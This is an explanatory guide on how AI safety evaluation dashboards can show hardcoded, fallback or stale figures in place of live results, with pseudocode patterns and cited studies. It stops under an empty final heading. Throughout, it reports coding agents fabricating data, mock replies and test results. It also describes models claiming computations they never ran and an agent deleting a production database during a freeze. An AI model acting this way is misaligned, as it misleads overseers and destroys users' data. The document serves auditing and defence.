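# Verifying that AI evaluation dashboards report live system data, not defaults

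## How a number reaches an evaluation dashboard

An evaluation dashboard is a page that shows summary figures from tests or monitoring of an AI system. A typical figure is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. Some dashboards are public pages where developers report safety scores, and others are internal tools. Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard*, for example, documents a screen that summarizes red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The screen shows an overall risk level, the number of attacks, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that drew out harmful content.

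A figure on an evaluation dashboard may be calculated from records of real tests, or it may be a constant that a developer typed in months ago, a default that appears when the database does not respond, or an old result. These look the same on the screen, and readers normally assume the figure was calculated from real tests. There appears to be no survey of how often AI safety dashboards display these other values, so much of the evidence comes from neighboring areas such as coding agents, scientific publishing, industrial control and financial audit.

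Suppose a company's dashboard has a tile reading "harmful-compliance rate 2.0%, last 24 hours". The tile summarizes 1,000 attempts to get a harmful answer out of the company's model. The company's software graded 800 answers and marked 20 as harmful. The other 200 attempts failed and produced no answer. The 2.0% is 20 divided by all 1,000 attempts, but the rate would be 2.5% if only the 800 graded attempts were counted.

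### From test input to tile

Each attempt begins with a test input, here a prompt that asks for something harmful. The evaluation harness is the software that sends a list of these prompts to the model one by one, collects the outputs and has them graded. The harness can be given the wrong list, because developers often try it out on a handful of prompts. If nobody switches back to the full set, the tile shows results for only that handful. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, recommends small trial runs and a tag on every log that marks the run as debugging, development or final test.

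The harness then calls the model with a prompt, a model name and some settings, and gets back an answer or an error. It may instead reuse a stored answer. Inspect, an open-source harness from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does this if the user turns on caching. UK AISI says stored answers last a week by default, and the harness looks them up partly by model name. Many model names are aliases that point to a newer version after an update, so the cache can keep returning the old version's answers. A tile labeled "last 24 hours" could then be based on six-day-old answers from a model that the company has since replaced.

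The harness keeps a run record of each attempt, with the input, output, model version, time, grade and any error. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for logs in general, with error codes and timestamps among the metadata. The example has 1,000 such records, 200 of which contain an error instead of an answer. A program can misinterpret even genuine records if it reads them carelessly. Inspect writes a log even when a run is interrupted, so UK AISI's *Log Files* advises users to check that the log's status, which covers the whole run, is "success" before they analyze anything. When a user retries an interrupted run, Inspect creates a new log and tries to reuse the samples that had already finished, so a log file with today's date can contain answers from last week.

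A grader, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, takes the answer and returns a score. Dreadnode's screen shows scores from 0 to 1 and excludes anything below 0.3 from the attack success rate. False values enter at this step when a grader crashes and the harness records "safe" by default, or when a developer has put in a temporary grader that passes everything. People can also change grades afterwards, often for good reason. Dreadnode lets reviewers reclassify a finding that the judge model got wrong. When someone changes a score in Inspect, it keeps the original and records who made the change and why.

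Aggregation turns the 1,000 run records, 800 of them with a grade, into one number, and someone has to decide which records to include. Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs before they analyzed a set of cybersecurity tests. Such filtering is ordinary, but it changes which runs the number describes. The number can also stop matching the records. Inspect stores the aggregate result alongside the individual samples and recalculates it after a score edit, unless the user turns recalculation off to save time during a batch of edits. If the user then forgets to run it at the end, the log holds the corrected grades but still shows a rate calculated from the old ones.

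The result is stored, and a later evaluation may reuse it instead of producing a new one. An evaluation product from the company LatticeFlow AI does this by default. LatticeFlow AI's *Caching* explains that the software reuses task results from earlier evaluations when it has them, since running a task can take many model queries. Another feature lets a user download the full log of a run and upload it to a different AI application. LatticeFlow AI's *Download and Upload Evidence* presents this as a way to reproduce results without further model calls, but it also means that a figure from real runs of one system can appear under the name of another.

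When someone opens the dashboard, its program queries the store for the model's rate over the last 24 hours. A wrong filter returns the rate for another model or for a test database. If the query returns no data, the program still has to display something, and a programmer may have set it to display zero.

The last stage is display, where the page turns 0.02 into "2.0%". The figure may instead be fixed text in the page, with no query behind it. UK AISI warns that logs sometimes contain NaN ("not a number", which a program can get from dividing zero by zero) and that the parsers built into web browsers cannot read it. The page must still display something in place of that value. The label needs as much checking as the number, because "last 24 hours" may also be fixed text, which stays on the tile whatever period the query covers.

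### Live values and their substitutes

The substitutes fall into a few kinds, and all of them can produce the same tile.

| Kind of value | Meaning | How the tile could come to read 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Live value | A displayed figure that a program computed from run records of the named system within the stated period | The program found 20 harmful answers in the last day's 1,000 attempts |
| Hardcoded value | A figure that someone wrote into the program or page in place of a calculation | A developer typed "2.0%" while designing the page |
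| Stub | A stand-in for unfinished or replaced code that returns a fixed answer | The function that should calculate the rate returns 0.02 whatever the records contain |
| Fallback value | A value that the program substitutes when it cannot obtain the real one | The database did not respond, and the program showed its default |
| Stale value | A figure that a program once computed from records but that is older than the display implies | Last Tuesday's run gave 2.0%, and no run has finished since |

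The kinds overlap in practice. A fallback may be a constant in the code or the last good result, in which case it is also stale. Fallbacks are harder to catch than hardcoded figures, which are always visible, because they appear only when something has gone wrong. An inspector who visits while the database is working will see a live value and may conclude that the tile always shows one.

An old figure is stale only if the page leads people to expect a newer one. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) showed how the company's models scored on tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), factual errors and conflicting instructions. The page was marked "Last updated: May 14, 2025", and OpenAI promised periodic updates and described the contents as "only intended to provide a snapshot". A score on such a page can be genuine, meaning that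 a program computed it from real runs, without being live. The same score would have been stale within a day or two if it had been labeled "last 24 hours".

Dates let a reader put two scores in order, which matters because a model's score can change between publications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July 2026, compares the new models with older ones, using scores from the older models' latest versions. The card warns that these may differ slightly from the scores at launch, and that scores outside its own table are generally not directly comparable because policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI now publishes such cards regularly, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for one model dated October 29, 2026. Two different scores for what looks like the same model can both be real, and if a dashboard shows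 one without its date, the reader can't tell whether it is the earlier or the later one. A date doesn't resolve every doubt about a snapshot, since OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to publish, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) pointed out at the launch.

### Real runs and good tests

Even if a program computed the 2.0% from real runs, the test may lack what evaluators call construct validity, which means it may not measure the concept it is supposed to measure. The company's 1,000 prompts might be so mild that almost any model would refuse them. The tile would then be live, but readers would learn little about safety from it.

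Dubois and colleagues tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with ten runs of each challenge, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read the transcripts of low-scoring attempts, they found several in which the model had declined key steps, often because it judged them "too dangerous". The scores came from real runs, but they probably understated what the models could do, since some of the failures were refusals.

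Checking where a number came from would not have caught that problem, just as reading the test design would not catch a hardcoded 2.0%. It makes sense to check the number's origin first, because there is no point debating the quality of a test that didn't produce it. Problems with origin and test quality are harder to tell apart in the grader. A grader that sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one is a weakness in the test, but one that returns "safe" without reading the answer is a stub, and the resulting number is not a measurement.

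### Why the figure alone cannot settle the matter

Keita and Homan (2026) present two small tables of results in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. Each gives accuracy and a related score for four language models judging whether a text is positive or negative. The scores range from 91.5 to 94.7 in one table and from 74.6 to 91.3 in the other. Keita and Homan tell the reader that one table comes from a real training run and that a language model invented the other, then ask which is real, but both are invented.

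This is a demonstration rather than an experiment. Keita and Homan did not measure how often people guess correctly, and neither table was real, so there was no correct guess to make. It does illustrate that neither the tidy table nor the untidy one is recognizably fake. Their conclusion that scientific review "evaluates the plausibility of results, not their authenticity" applies even more to a dashboard tile, which shows a single number and no description of the method.

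Looking at the tile can sometimes show that its figure is false. A rate of 2.0% from 30 attempts must be wrong, because one harmful answer in 30 is already 3.3%. A tile that stayed at 2.0% all week would also look suspicious if it covered 1,000 independent attempts a day, each with a 2% chance of ending in a harmful answer, because exactly 20 harmful answers would turn up on only about 9% of days. But a harness that sends the same prompts every day and takes its answers from a week-long cache would also give an unbroken 2.0%, from real records. Passing these checks is even weaker evidence that a figure is real, because anyone who invents a figure can make it fit the arithmetic and vary it a little from day to day.

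### Accident, convenience and fabrication

Auditors have to get their evidence from the systems that feed the dashboard, and how much of it they can trust depends on how the false value reached the display.

Some false values are accidents, as when a query times out and the dashboard shows an old default without anyone noticing. The people who run the dashboard would want to know about the error and have had no reason to alter their records, so the company's ordinary run records and error logs are good evidence. Comparing them with the value on the tile will usually expose the error.

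Developers add other stand-in values knowingly, for convenience and without meaning to deceive anyone. A developer may have needed something to show on the dashboard tile before the rest of the system existed, or a team may have reused old results to save the cost of new model calls. The run records may be accurate and still not show that this happened, so the auditor has to read the program, its settings and the history of changes to both, and ask the developers about them.

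Deliberate fabrication is harder to detect, because the person responsible may also control the records. Keita and Homan list several ways to do it in research. An author can invent numbers, edit them after the run, alter the logs to match, or write a script that prints plausible results without doing the work. An author can also run an experiment many times and report only the best run. The records shown are then genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but there is no count of the unreported runs. Keita and Homan argue that documentation standards help honest researchers avoid mistakes but do nothing to stop dishonest ones. They want a signed record from a process that the author does not control.

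The relative frequency of the three causes on dashboards is unknown. The nearest figures are from science in general. Keita and Homan cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, and up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates may be higher, and they may not apply to company dashboards.

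The causes can also follow one another on the same tile. A developer types in 2.0% to test the layout and forgets to remove it. Months later, a manager learns the number is a placeholder and leaves it up through a board meeting. The code doesn't change, so an auditor who wants to know whether anyone lied will need messages and meeting notes that show who knew and when.

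## How fixed and placeholder values get into the code

The code that puts a false 2.0% on the tile can look ordinary and is often only a few lines long. The documented cases come from a journal app, climate research, automated science and a business database. No published case appears to concern an AI safety dashboard.

### Six patterns

The simplest pattern is a stub left over from a prototype. The function that will eventually calculate the rate returns a constant for now.

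```
function harmful_rate(records):
    return 0.02          # TODO: calculate this from the records
```

The function takes the run records as input but doesn't use them. Elsewhere in the program, a reader sees only the call `harmful_rate(records)`, which looks like a calculation. The comment shows that the function is a stub, but someone may later delete the comment and leave the number.

Sample data is harder to spot, because the calculation is real.

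```
records = load("sample_records.json")             # 50 made-up records, 1 harmful
rate = count_harmful(records) / count(records)    # 1 / 50 = 0.02
```

A dashboard tile can calculate its value from a sample file instead of live data. For example, someone makes up fifty records so that the team can test the page, and nobody replaces the file with a database query before launch. An auditor who checks the arithmetic will find no errors, and the tile will even change if someone edits the sample file.

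The next pattern comes from error handling. Programmers often wrap a step that might fail, such as a database query, in code that catches any error, so that one failure doesn't crash the whole page. They then have to decide what the page shows when that step fails.

```
try:
    rate = query_rate(model, last_24_hours)
catch any error:
    rate = 0.02
```

Since this code doesn't log the error, the staff have no reason to look into it when the tile switches to the fallback value.

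A query can also succeed but return nothing, for example because no tests ran that day. Many programs turn the missing value into a zero.

```
rate = query_rate(model, last_24_hours)     # empty if no records match
tile.show(rate or 0)                        # if empty, show 0
```

This tile shows 0.0%, the best possible score for harmful compliance, so a day without tests looks like a day of perfect behavior. Applied to single grades, the same shortcut counts a failed attempt as harmless, which can turn 2.5% into 2.0%. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from a climate-information system. The system's hazard search returned nothing for a coastal city prone to storm surges because the source's location data had gaps. The system's answers repeated that there were no recorded disasters, which a lay reader could easily take to mean that the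 city was safe.

A query can return no results even when matching records exist. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent nearly identical searches to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. A search for "vp" returned 28,417 people and a search for "vice_president" returned none, yet both responses carried the standard code for success. Similarly, if a dashboard queried for answers graded "unsafe" but the database used the word "harmful", it would count zero harmful answers without raising an error.

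The same service ignored a company-size filter when the range had a hyphen instead of a comma, and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. This is arguably worse than returning zero, because a large number looks less suspicious. If a database ignored the "last 24 hours" filter, the tile would show the rate for the model's whole history. Li and colleagues made 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors and found that the outcome depended on how the vendor had documented its rules. All 111 bad calls produced a proper error when software could check the rule automatically, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the rule appeared only in a written description.

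The fifth pattern is a configuration flag. Teams often build a demonstration mode for sales meetings or for developers without access to the real database.

```
if settings.demo_mode:
    return 0.02
return query_rate(model, last_24_hours)
```

The last line contains the correct query, but an auditor who reads only the code can't tell whether it ever runs. That depends on the live server's settings, which may differ from those on the developer's machine. If demonstration mode is on by default, moving to a new server can bring the 0.02 back months after someone switched the mode off.

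The last of the six is a cache that never expires.

```
if cache.has("harmful_rate"):
    return cache.get("harmful_rate")
rate = query_rate(model, last_24_hours)
cache.save("harmful_rate", rate)            # no expiry time
return rate
```

The first person to open the page gets a live value, and everyone afterwards gets that same number. The program also saves the rate under a name that leaves out the model, so the tile keeps showing the old rate after the company replaces the model. Kuznetsov and colleagues found a cache with the same naming fault. Their program saved weather observations by variable, years and location, but not by month. A later request for the whole year got a file covering only June to August, and that file became the baseline for a comparison of several climate models. The message about the cached file didn't mention months either, so nothing on the screen pointed to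 the error.

### Why coding agents make this more pressing

People wrote all of these patterns long before language models could program. The problem is more pressing with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit code with little supervision, because the person who asked for the page may never read its code. Agents also have a documented tendency to make up material to finish a task when the real material is missing.

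In January 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab published a study of this kind of development. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and recorded hundreds of failures. One application was a journal with a button to summarize the day's entry. The button called an outside AI service that requires a key, a kind of password that identifies the customer. The agent had put in a placeholder key instead of asking for a real one, so the call failed. The user instead saw a hardcoded reply that began "Today was a good day…", which someone who had had a good day might have mistaken for a real summary. This is the same error-handling pattern, except that the fixed value is a sentence instead of 0.02.

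DAPLab concluded that the agents prioritized code that runs over code that is correct, and repeatedly suppressed errors. Its tests date from November 2025 and newer models have since replaced the ones involved, so the failures may be less frequent now. Defaults such as `rate = 0.02` usually sit in error-handling code, and there is some evidence that this code gets little testing. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of code changes that five coding agents had submitted to software projects. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested, with tests missing as much as 86.0% of it in Java and 81.0% in Python. The tests that do exist may run against mocks instead of the real database.

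Agents sometimes write a false value only after an honest attempt has failed. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published physics papers, describes a typical sequence. The agent writes plausible simulation code and runs into errors or slow performance. It then gives up on finding the cause and fills the output files from simplified formulas, hardcoded values or hand-fitted curves. The files have the required format, so the substitution is hard to see from them alone.

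A developer who tells an agent that it may report failure can expect it to disclose synthetic data more often, but probably not to use it less often. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, asked seven models for reports based on data files that were empty or far too thin. One version of the prompt forbade the agent to stop or report failure, and the other omitted that ban. They ran every combination of model and task three times with each version, for 63 runs per version. The agents completed the report with synthetic data in 36 runs with the ban and 35 without it, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 13 runs to 2.

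Some of the fabrications included fake supporting evidence. In another task, an agent had no key for the AI service it was supposed to call. It wrote a mock reply with a plausible message ID and usage figures, then analyzed that reply as if the call had succeeded. In an evaluation harness, such a reply could be mistaken for a real run record.

Agents that use data services also tend to miss the silent failures described above. When Li and colleagues tested twelve models on services that returned misleading empty results, the models detected the problem in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they falsely told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% they invented a figure.

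Invented values may be less common than real values reported in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The benchmark's own judge, a language model, checked separately for hardcoded values and almost never found any. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) also calls invented results rare. In its example, an agent couldn't read a study's tables because they were images, so it put assumed values into its code, labeled the step a reconstruction and calculated precise statistics from those values.

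Research papers contain many more numbers than dashboards do, so the four-in-five proportion may not hold for dashboards. Still, it suggests that an auditor who searches the code only for typed-in constants could miss a more common problem, a real rate that belongs to another model or another week.

### Random numbers in place of climate data

A false value can also be random. Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems their group had built for climate and environmental research. In one type of incident, a download failed and the agent filled the empty variables from a random-number generator. The variables' names suggested climate-model output, so later steps in the program would have treated the random numbers as real data. A single line of code could do the same for the tile.

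```
harmful_rate_24h = random_between(0.015, 0.025)     # query failed
```

Such a figure would get past anyone who was looking for a number that never changes.

The group responded with a program that checks agent-written code before it runs and blocks any code containing this pattern. The check has since caught real cases. Early versions of the systems had also published made-up climate averages and lookup tables with high stated confidence, citing real datasets that had nothing to do with them. The group then banned synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its real source must now return an explicit failure that is marked as low confidence and names what is missing.

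These automatic checks are a sensible first step for a dashboard team, and they can look for hard-coded results as well as randomly generated ones. But they find only the patterns someone has listed, so a sample file with a harmless name would probably get through. Kuznetsov and colleagues also warn that their catalogue illustrates types of failure and can't be used to work out how common each type is.

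### Summaries of calculations that never ran

Some programs leave the wording of a result to a language model. A dashboard tile could work like this:

```
tile.text = language_model("Summarize the last day's harmful-compliance results")
```

No line here calculates a rate. A model without access to the run records can still write a sentence containing "2.0%", and may add that it has just recalculated the figure. Something similar happened in one of the climate systems when data extraction failed. The table arrived empty, but the program still gave a confident answer without warning the user.

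Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, audited model responses for claims that a machine had run a computation and returned a result. Their benchmark had 436 calculation problems from atmospheric science textbooks. Models answered in two formats, writing a program that the benchmark's software then ran or working the answer out in prose. The audit searched every stored response from the eight combinations of model and settings that had been tested in both formats. The team reported the results in August 2026.

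The search flagged 26 responses. Following a written rule, two automated annotators labeled a response fabricated if it stated as fact that a run had been completed, and honest if it only hedged or described a plan. They agreed on 25. Two domain experts then reviewed the responses labeled fabricated, along with the code that had actually run and its output, and confirmed ten. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate science, and two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, another fairly small model. The search found none from the leading models.

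Ten is a lower bound because the search matched only particular wordings and left out the models' reasoning traces. The audit shows that models sometimes claim to have run computations that never ran, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The leading models did make a milder version of the mistake. One problem required a particular set of published coefficients for the spread of a smoke plume. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its code used a different set. The benchmark exposed the mismatch because it had the code as well as the claim. A dashboard that keeps only the model's sentence would not allow this check. It is safer to have ordinary code calculate the rate and insert it into the text, with the model writing only the surrounding words.

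### The Replit incident

The best-known case of an agent inventing data is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it daily. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports. He also wrote that it had been "lying about our unit test" (an automated check of one small piece of code). In a later video, he described a database of 4,000 records full of fictional people and said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this.

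The agent then deleted the application's live database during a freeze on code changes. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion erased records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

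The accounts of fake data and false test results come from Lemkin's own posts and video. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad's reply was mostly about the deleted database. If Lemkin is right, the false test results matter as much as the fictional people, because developers rely on tests to detect problems like fake data. Separate databases would have made the deletion less likely, but they help less with sample data, since a finished page can still be reading from the development database.

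### Should a page fall back at all?

Developers can have reasonable grounds for using fallbacks. A dashboard may have thirty tiles, and one failed query shouldn't take down the other twenty-nine, especially during an outage, when staff need the page most. Many faults clear within seconds, and if a tile showed an error every time, people might learn to ignore errors. Yesterday's rate is also usually a fair guide to today's.

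These are good arguments for keeping the page up and sometimes for showing an old figure, but not for showing a 0.02 that nobody measured. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that replacing one run of a climate model with an equivalent run of the same model may do no statistical harm, but replacing it with a run of a different model configuration changes what the result means. They say the program should declare the change in both cases. By the same reasoning, a dashboard might show the last good rate for the same model, with its date, but not the rate for the model's predecessor.

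The alternative is for the one tile to fail visibly while the rest of the page carries on.

```
try:
    tile.show(query_rate(model, last_24_hours))
catch any error:
    log(error)
    tile.show("No current figure: database not responding")
```

Visible failures get repaired sooner. In one of the climate systems, a broken search component returned "no relevant documents found" instead of an error, and nobody knew it was broken until a later review of the logs turned up 28 identical crashes. Visible failures also do less harm on a safety dashboard, where a blank tile may delay a decision by a few hours, but a false 2.0% could contribute to a company's decision to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

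A labeled substitute, such as "2.0%, last good figure, December 3", is a fair compromise if the label stays with the number. Yang and colleagues found that agents often admitted a limitation in a separate section of a report but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged. Labels are even easier to lose in software. For example, if a program saves the substitute as an ordinary 0.02, an automatic rule that blocks the release of any model with a rate above 3% will let the model through, even if the dashboard tile labels the figure as old. The program should record the current rate as missing and store the old figure in a separate field.

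## How failed evaluation runs turn into scores

In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 attempts ended without a grade, and the program behind the tile still has to handle them. How it does so often depends on a default in the harness or on the way the code adds up scores, rather than on anyone's deliberate choice, and it can change the harmful-compliance rate more than a real change in the model would.

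### From an error to a number

Attempts fail at different points. If the model's server refuses the connection, the run record contains no answer. A timeout, where the harness stops waiting, can come before the first word or partway through a reply. An answer is truncated when it reaches the maximum length the harness allows, so the record holds part of a reply, or nothing if the model used the whole limit on hidden reasoning. A grade is unreadable when the model's answer is complete but the grader returns something the program can't interpret. This failure is the easiest to repair because the company can grade the stored answer again without calling the model.

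When an attempt fails, whatever the cause, the program can count it as harmless, count it as harmful, leave it out or reuse an earlier result. The same run records give very different rates depending on which of these it does.

| What the program does with the 200 failed attempts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as harmless | 20 / 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Leaves them out | 20 / 800 | 2.5% |
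| Reuses yesterday's grades for the same prompts, 12 of them harmful | 32 / 1,000 | 3.2% |
| Counts them as harmful | 220 / 1,000 | 22.0% |

Reusing old grades pulls the rate toward its past value. If the company has just switched models, this hides part of any deterioration or improvement.

Scoring every failed run as zero can make a model look less capable or safer, depending on the test. In a test of ability, zero means a wrong answer, so failed runs lower the score and the developer has a reason to investigate them. Failed runs make the model look safer in a test of harmful compliance, because zero there means a harmless answer. The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, where a low score suggests that the model is less dangerous.

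### Bounds for the missing results

Suppose the harness makes N attempts, G of them get a grade, and H of the graded answers are harmful. Then F = N − G results are missing. If x of the missing answers would have been harmful, the rate over all attempts is (H + x) / N. Since x is unknown but must be between 0 and F, the rate must be between H / N and (H + F) / N. In the example, that range is 20/1,000 to 220/1,000, or 2.0% to 22.0%, and the company's tile shows the lowest rate consistent with its records.

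The width of this range is F / N, the share of attempts that failed. Ordinary error bars don't include this uncertainty. A standard 95% interval around 20 harmful answers in 800 runs from about 1.6% to 3.8%, but it assumes the 800 are a random sample and leaves out the 200 failed attempts. Running ten times as many prompts would narrow that interval, but the range from missing results would stay 20 points wide if a fifth of attempts kept failing.

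Leaving out the failures gives H / G, or 2.5%. This is exactly right if the missing answers would have been harmful at the same rate as the graded ones, which here means 5 of the 200. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, if an attempt's chance of failing is unrelated to whether its answer would have been harmful.

That assumption can easily be false. A refusal may take two sentences, while harmful instructions may run to several pages and are more likely to time out. Suppose a model complies with any given prompt one time in ten, half of the compliant answers time out, and no refusal does. Out of 1,000 attempts, the harness grades 950, finds 50 harmful, and reports 5.3% instead of 10%. Retrying each failed prompt until it returns an answer gives the same 5.3% on average, because a short refusal is more likely to finish before the timeout.

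The reported rate of harmful answers can also be too high. If a provider's safety filter blocks an answer and the harness records the block as a technical error, leaving it out removes a successful refusal from the count. A tile about the whole product should count the block as harmless. If the tile is about the model alone, the block doesn't show what the model would have written.

### Failures recorded as behavior

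*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) reports that failed calls were counted against the model. In its supply-chain simulation, four AI agents each run one company and decide every period how much to order. Each model made 288 decisions over six games. In the first round, 22 of the 288 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, as did 8 of those to GPT-6 Luna. The program treated each failed call as if the company had placed no valid order, so it entered an order of zero and logged a rule violation.

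The zero orders exaggerated the swings in ordering the study was meant to measure. The false violations also far outnumbered the real ones. When Amar reran the games and recorded failed calls separately, DeepSeek had one real violation in 288 decisions. Amar recommends that evaluations always separate what an agent decided from cases where it "never decided".

The failed calls don't explain every difference between the two rounds. Amar first attributed all of Luna's differences to them, then noticed that Luna's games with a simulated factory fire had no failed calls in either round. In one of those games, the measure of order swings at the top of the chain still went from 8.0 to 134.2 on a rerun with the same customer demand. A rate that changes after someone fixes the error handling may therefore have changed partly by chance.

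*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports a similar mistake. Its first run counted 30 episodes that ended in a connection error as failures. The researchers then decided to rerun such episodes and never count them. Later, the robot's vision service went offline, the agent answered that vision was down, and the grader marked the answer as a failure. The researchers now treat every episode with a connection error in that service as inconclusive, even if the agent succeeded, because discarding only the failures would raise the success rate. Similarly, a company would lower its harmful-compliance rate if it discarded harmful answers recorded during an outage but kept the harmless ones.

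An evaluation can also count failures in the model's favor. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent the 5,694 safety prompts in the AIRBench benchmark to two small models. They collected five answers per prompt from each model, then 150 more in a separate run. They don't count generation errors or gibberish as unsafe but keep both in the data, so each one counts as an answer that wasn't unsafe.

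Only 40 of the 28,470 answers in the five-answer run of Gemma 3n E4B were errors, as were 4 in the longer run of Qwen 2.5 7B and none in the other two runs. But Gemma's unsafe rate was only 0.63%, or about 180 answers, so counting the 40 errors as unsafe would raise it to 0.77%, an increase of more than a fifth. Leaving them out would hardly change it. When harm is rare, it makes sense to compare the number of failures with the number of harmful answers as well as the number of attempts. Readers can do so here because Broadwater and Broadwater published their definition and error counts.

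How to score gibberish is less certain. One of the two researchers graded 200 answers by hand, including ten that the automated judge had labeled gibberish. By the researcher's scores, six of those ten were safe and four would have counted as failures. Ten answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that garbled answers aren't always harmless.

Some faults are never recorded as failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of faults in the systems that serve language models, describes one that silently drops earlier turns of a conversation before the model replies. The model answers the shortened conversation correctly, and the run record looks complete. The bounds above don't account for such a fault because they cover only attempts that lack a grade.

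### Timeouts and length limits

Attempts that run out of time or space are the hardest to classify, because the cause may be the model, the limit or a slow server. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how attempts end on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for coding agents. They kept an attempt only if it ended in a pass, a completed wrong answer or a timeout. They filtered out the sandbox crashes, login errors and other infrastructure faults, about 27% of the original attempts, so as not to mistake them for model behavior.

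That is a reasonable purpose, but 27% is a large share of attempts to discard. If 60% of the remaining attempts passed, the pass rate over all attempts could be anywhere from 43.8% to 70.8%. The filter may also remove some failures that the agent caused. For instance, if an agent used up the machine's memory and crashed its sandbox, that attempt could be dropped along with those that failed because of the provider's outages.

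Buchanan and colleagues graded the timed-out attempts on whatever work the agent had left behind, and 11.8% passed. Counting every timeout as a failure would have missed those passes. Dropping the timeouts would have distorted the results more, because they made up over half of all failed attempts. A harmful-compliance test should also grade partial answers, since half a set of instructions may already contain the dangerous part.

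In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) retried attempts that failed because of brief technical faults, but gave a score of zero to any attempt that reached the limit of 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On 200 chess puzzles, Gemma 4 reached the limit 49 times with a plain prompt and 97 times with one written to encourage step-by-step reasoning. Leins and colleagues argue that these were the model's own failures because it had used all its tokens without answering. With the plain prompt, it solved 67 of the 200 puzzles, or 33.5%. Leaving out the 49 truncated attempts would have raised its accuracy to 44.4%.

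Amar treated the same kind of event as a failed call. When Amar raised the token limit from 4,000 to 12,000, DeepSeek's failures fell from 22 to 7, which suggests that the lower limit caused most of the original failures. In the remaining seven, the model spent all 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning, and Amar doubts that a higher limit would have helped. Either treatment is defensible if the page shows which one was used. On a safety dashboard, "truncated" is a better entry than "safe" for a missing answer. The missing answer did the user no harm, but it gives little evidence of what the model would have written with a higher limit.

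### Old answers in place of missing ones

In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) ran panels of 50 AI agents that repeatedly estimated a time of day after seeing their neighbors' estimates. If a request kept failing, the program reused the agent's previous estimate and marked it as a fallback. In a study of whether agents come to agree, a failed call therefore looks like an agent whose estimate has stopped changing.

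Fallbacks averaged at most 3.18% in any experimental condition, but one panel reached 37.87%. Hirota and colleagues excluded each agent's fallback entries from its own results, although its neighbors had already seen the reused values. They then repeated the analysis with every fallback included, and none of the main classifications changed. They acknowledge that this check can't show what the agents would have answered if the requests had worked.

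The marking made the check possible. If a dashboard reuses yesterday's grades without marking them, an auditor can't tell them from today's, and a long outage looks like stable model performance.

### When failures hardly matter

Harness errors are sometimes too rare to affect the result. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, with six attempts at each question. Of the 58,752 attempts, 5,823 failed. About 95% of these failures were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% were truncated responses and 0.1% (five attempts) were harness errors.

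Kelly and colleagues scored every missing answer as zero, which is the cautious choice in a test of ability. They also recalculated the results with every refusal, truncation and harness error counted as correct, to show the upper end of the range. The largest change was for Claude Fable 5.1, whose score rose from 49.7% to 54.7%, and only three pairs of neighboring models swapped places in the ranking. Missing answers have this much effect because the main score requires 16 correct answers in a row across four versions of a question, so one missing answer can fail the whole set. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the length limit in only 2.0% of its attempts, but these affected 14.7% of its question sets.

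The type of test probably explains much of the gap between five errors in 58,752 attempts and 27% on Terminal-Bench. Each attempt at *Humanity's First Exam* is a single question without tools, while a Terminal-Bench agent works through many steps in a sandbox, any of which can fail. If a company's test consists of single questions and 200 of 1,000 attempts fail, the company should fix the problem before debating the failure rate.

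### Testing a claim that the missing runs are harmless

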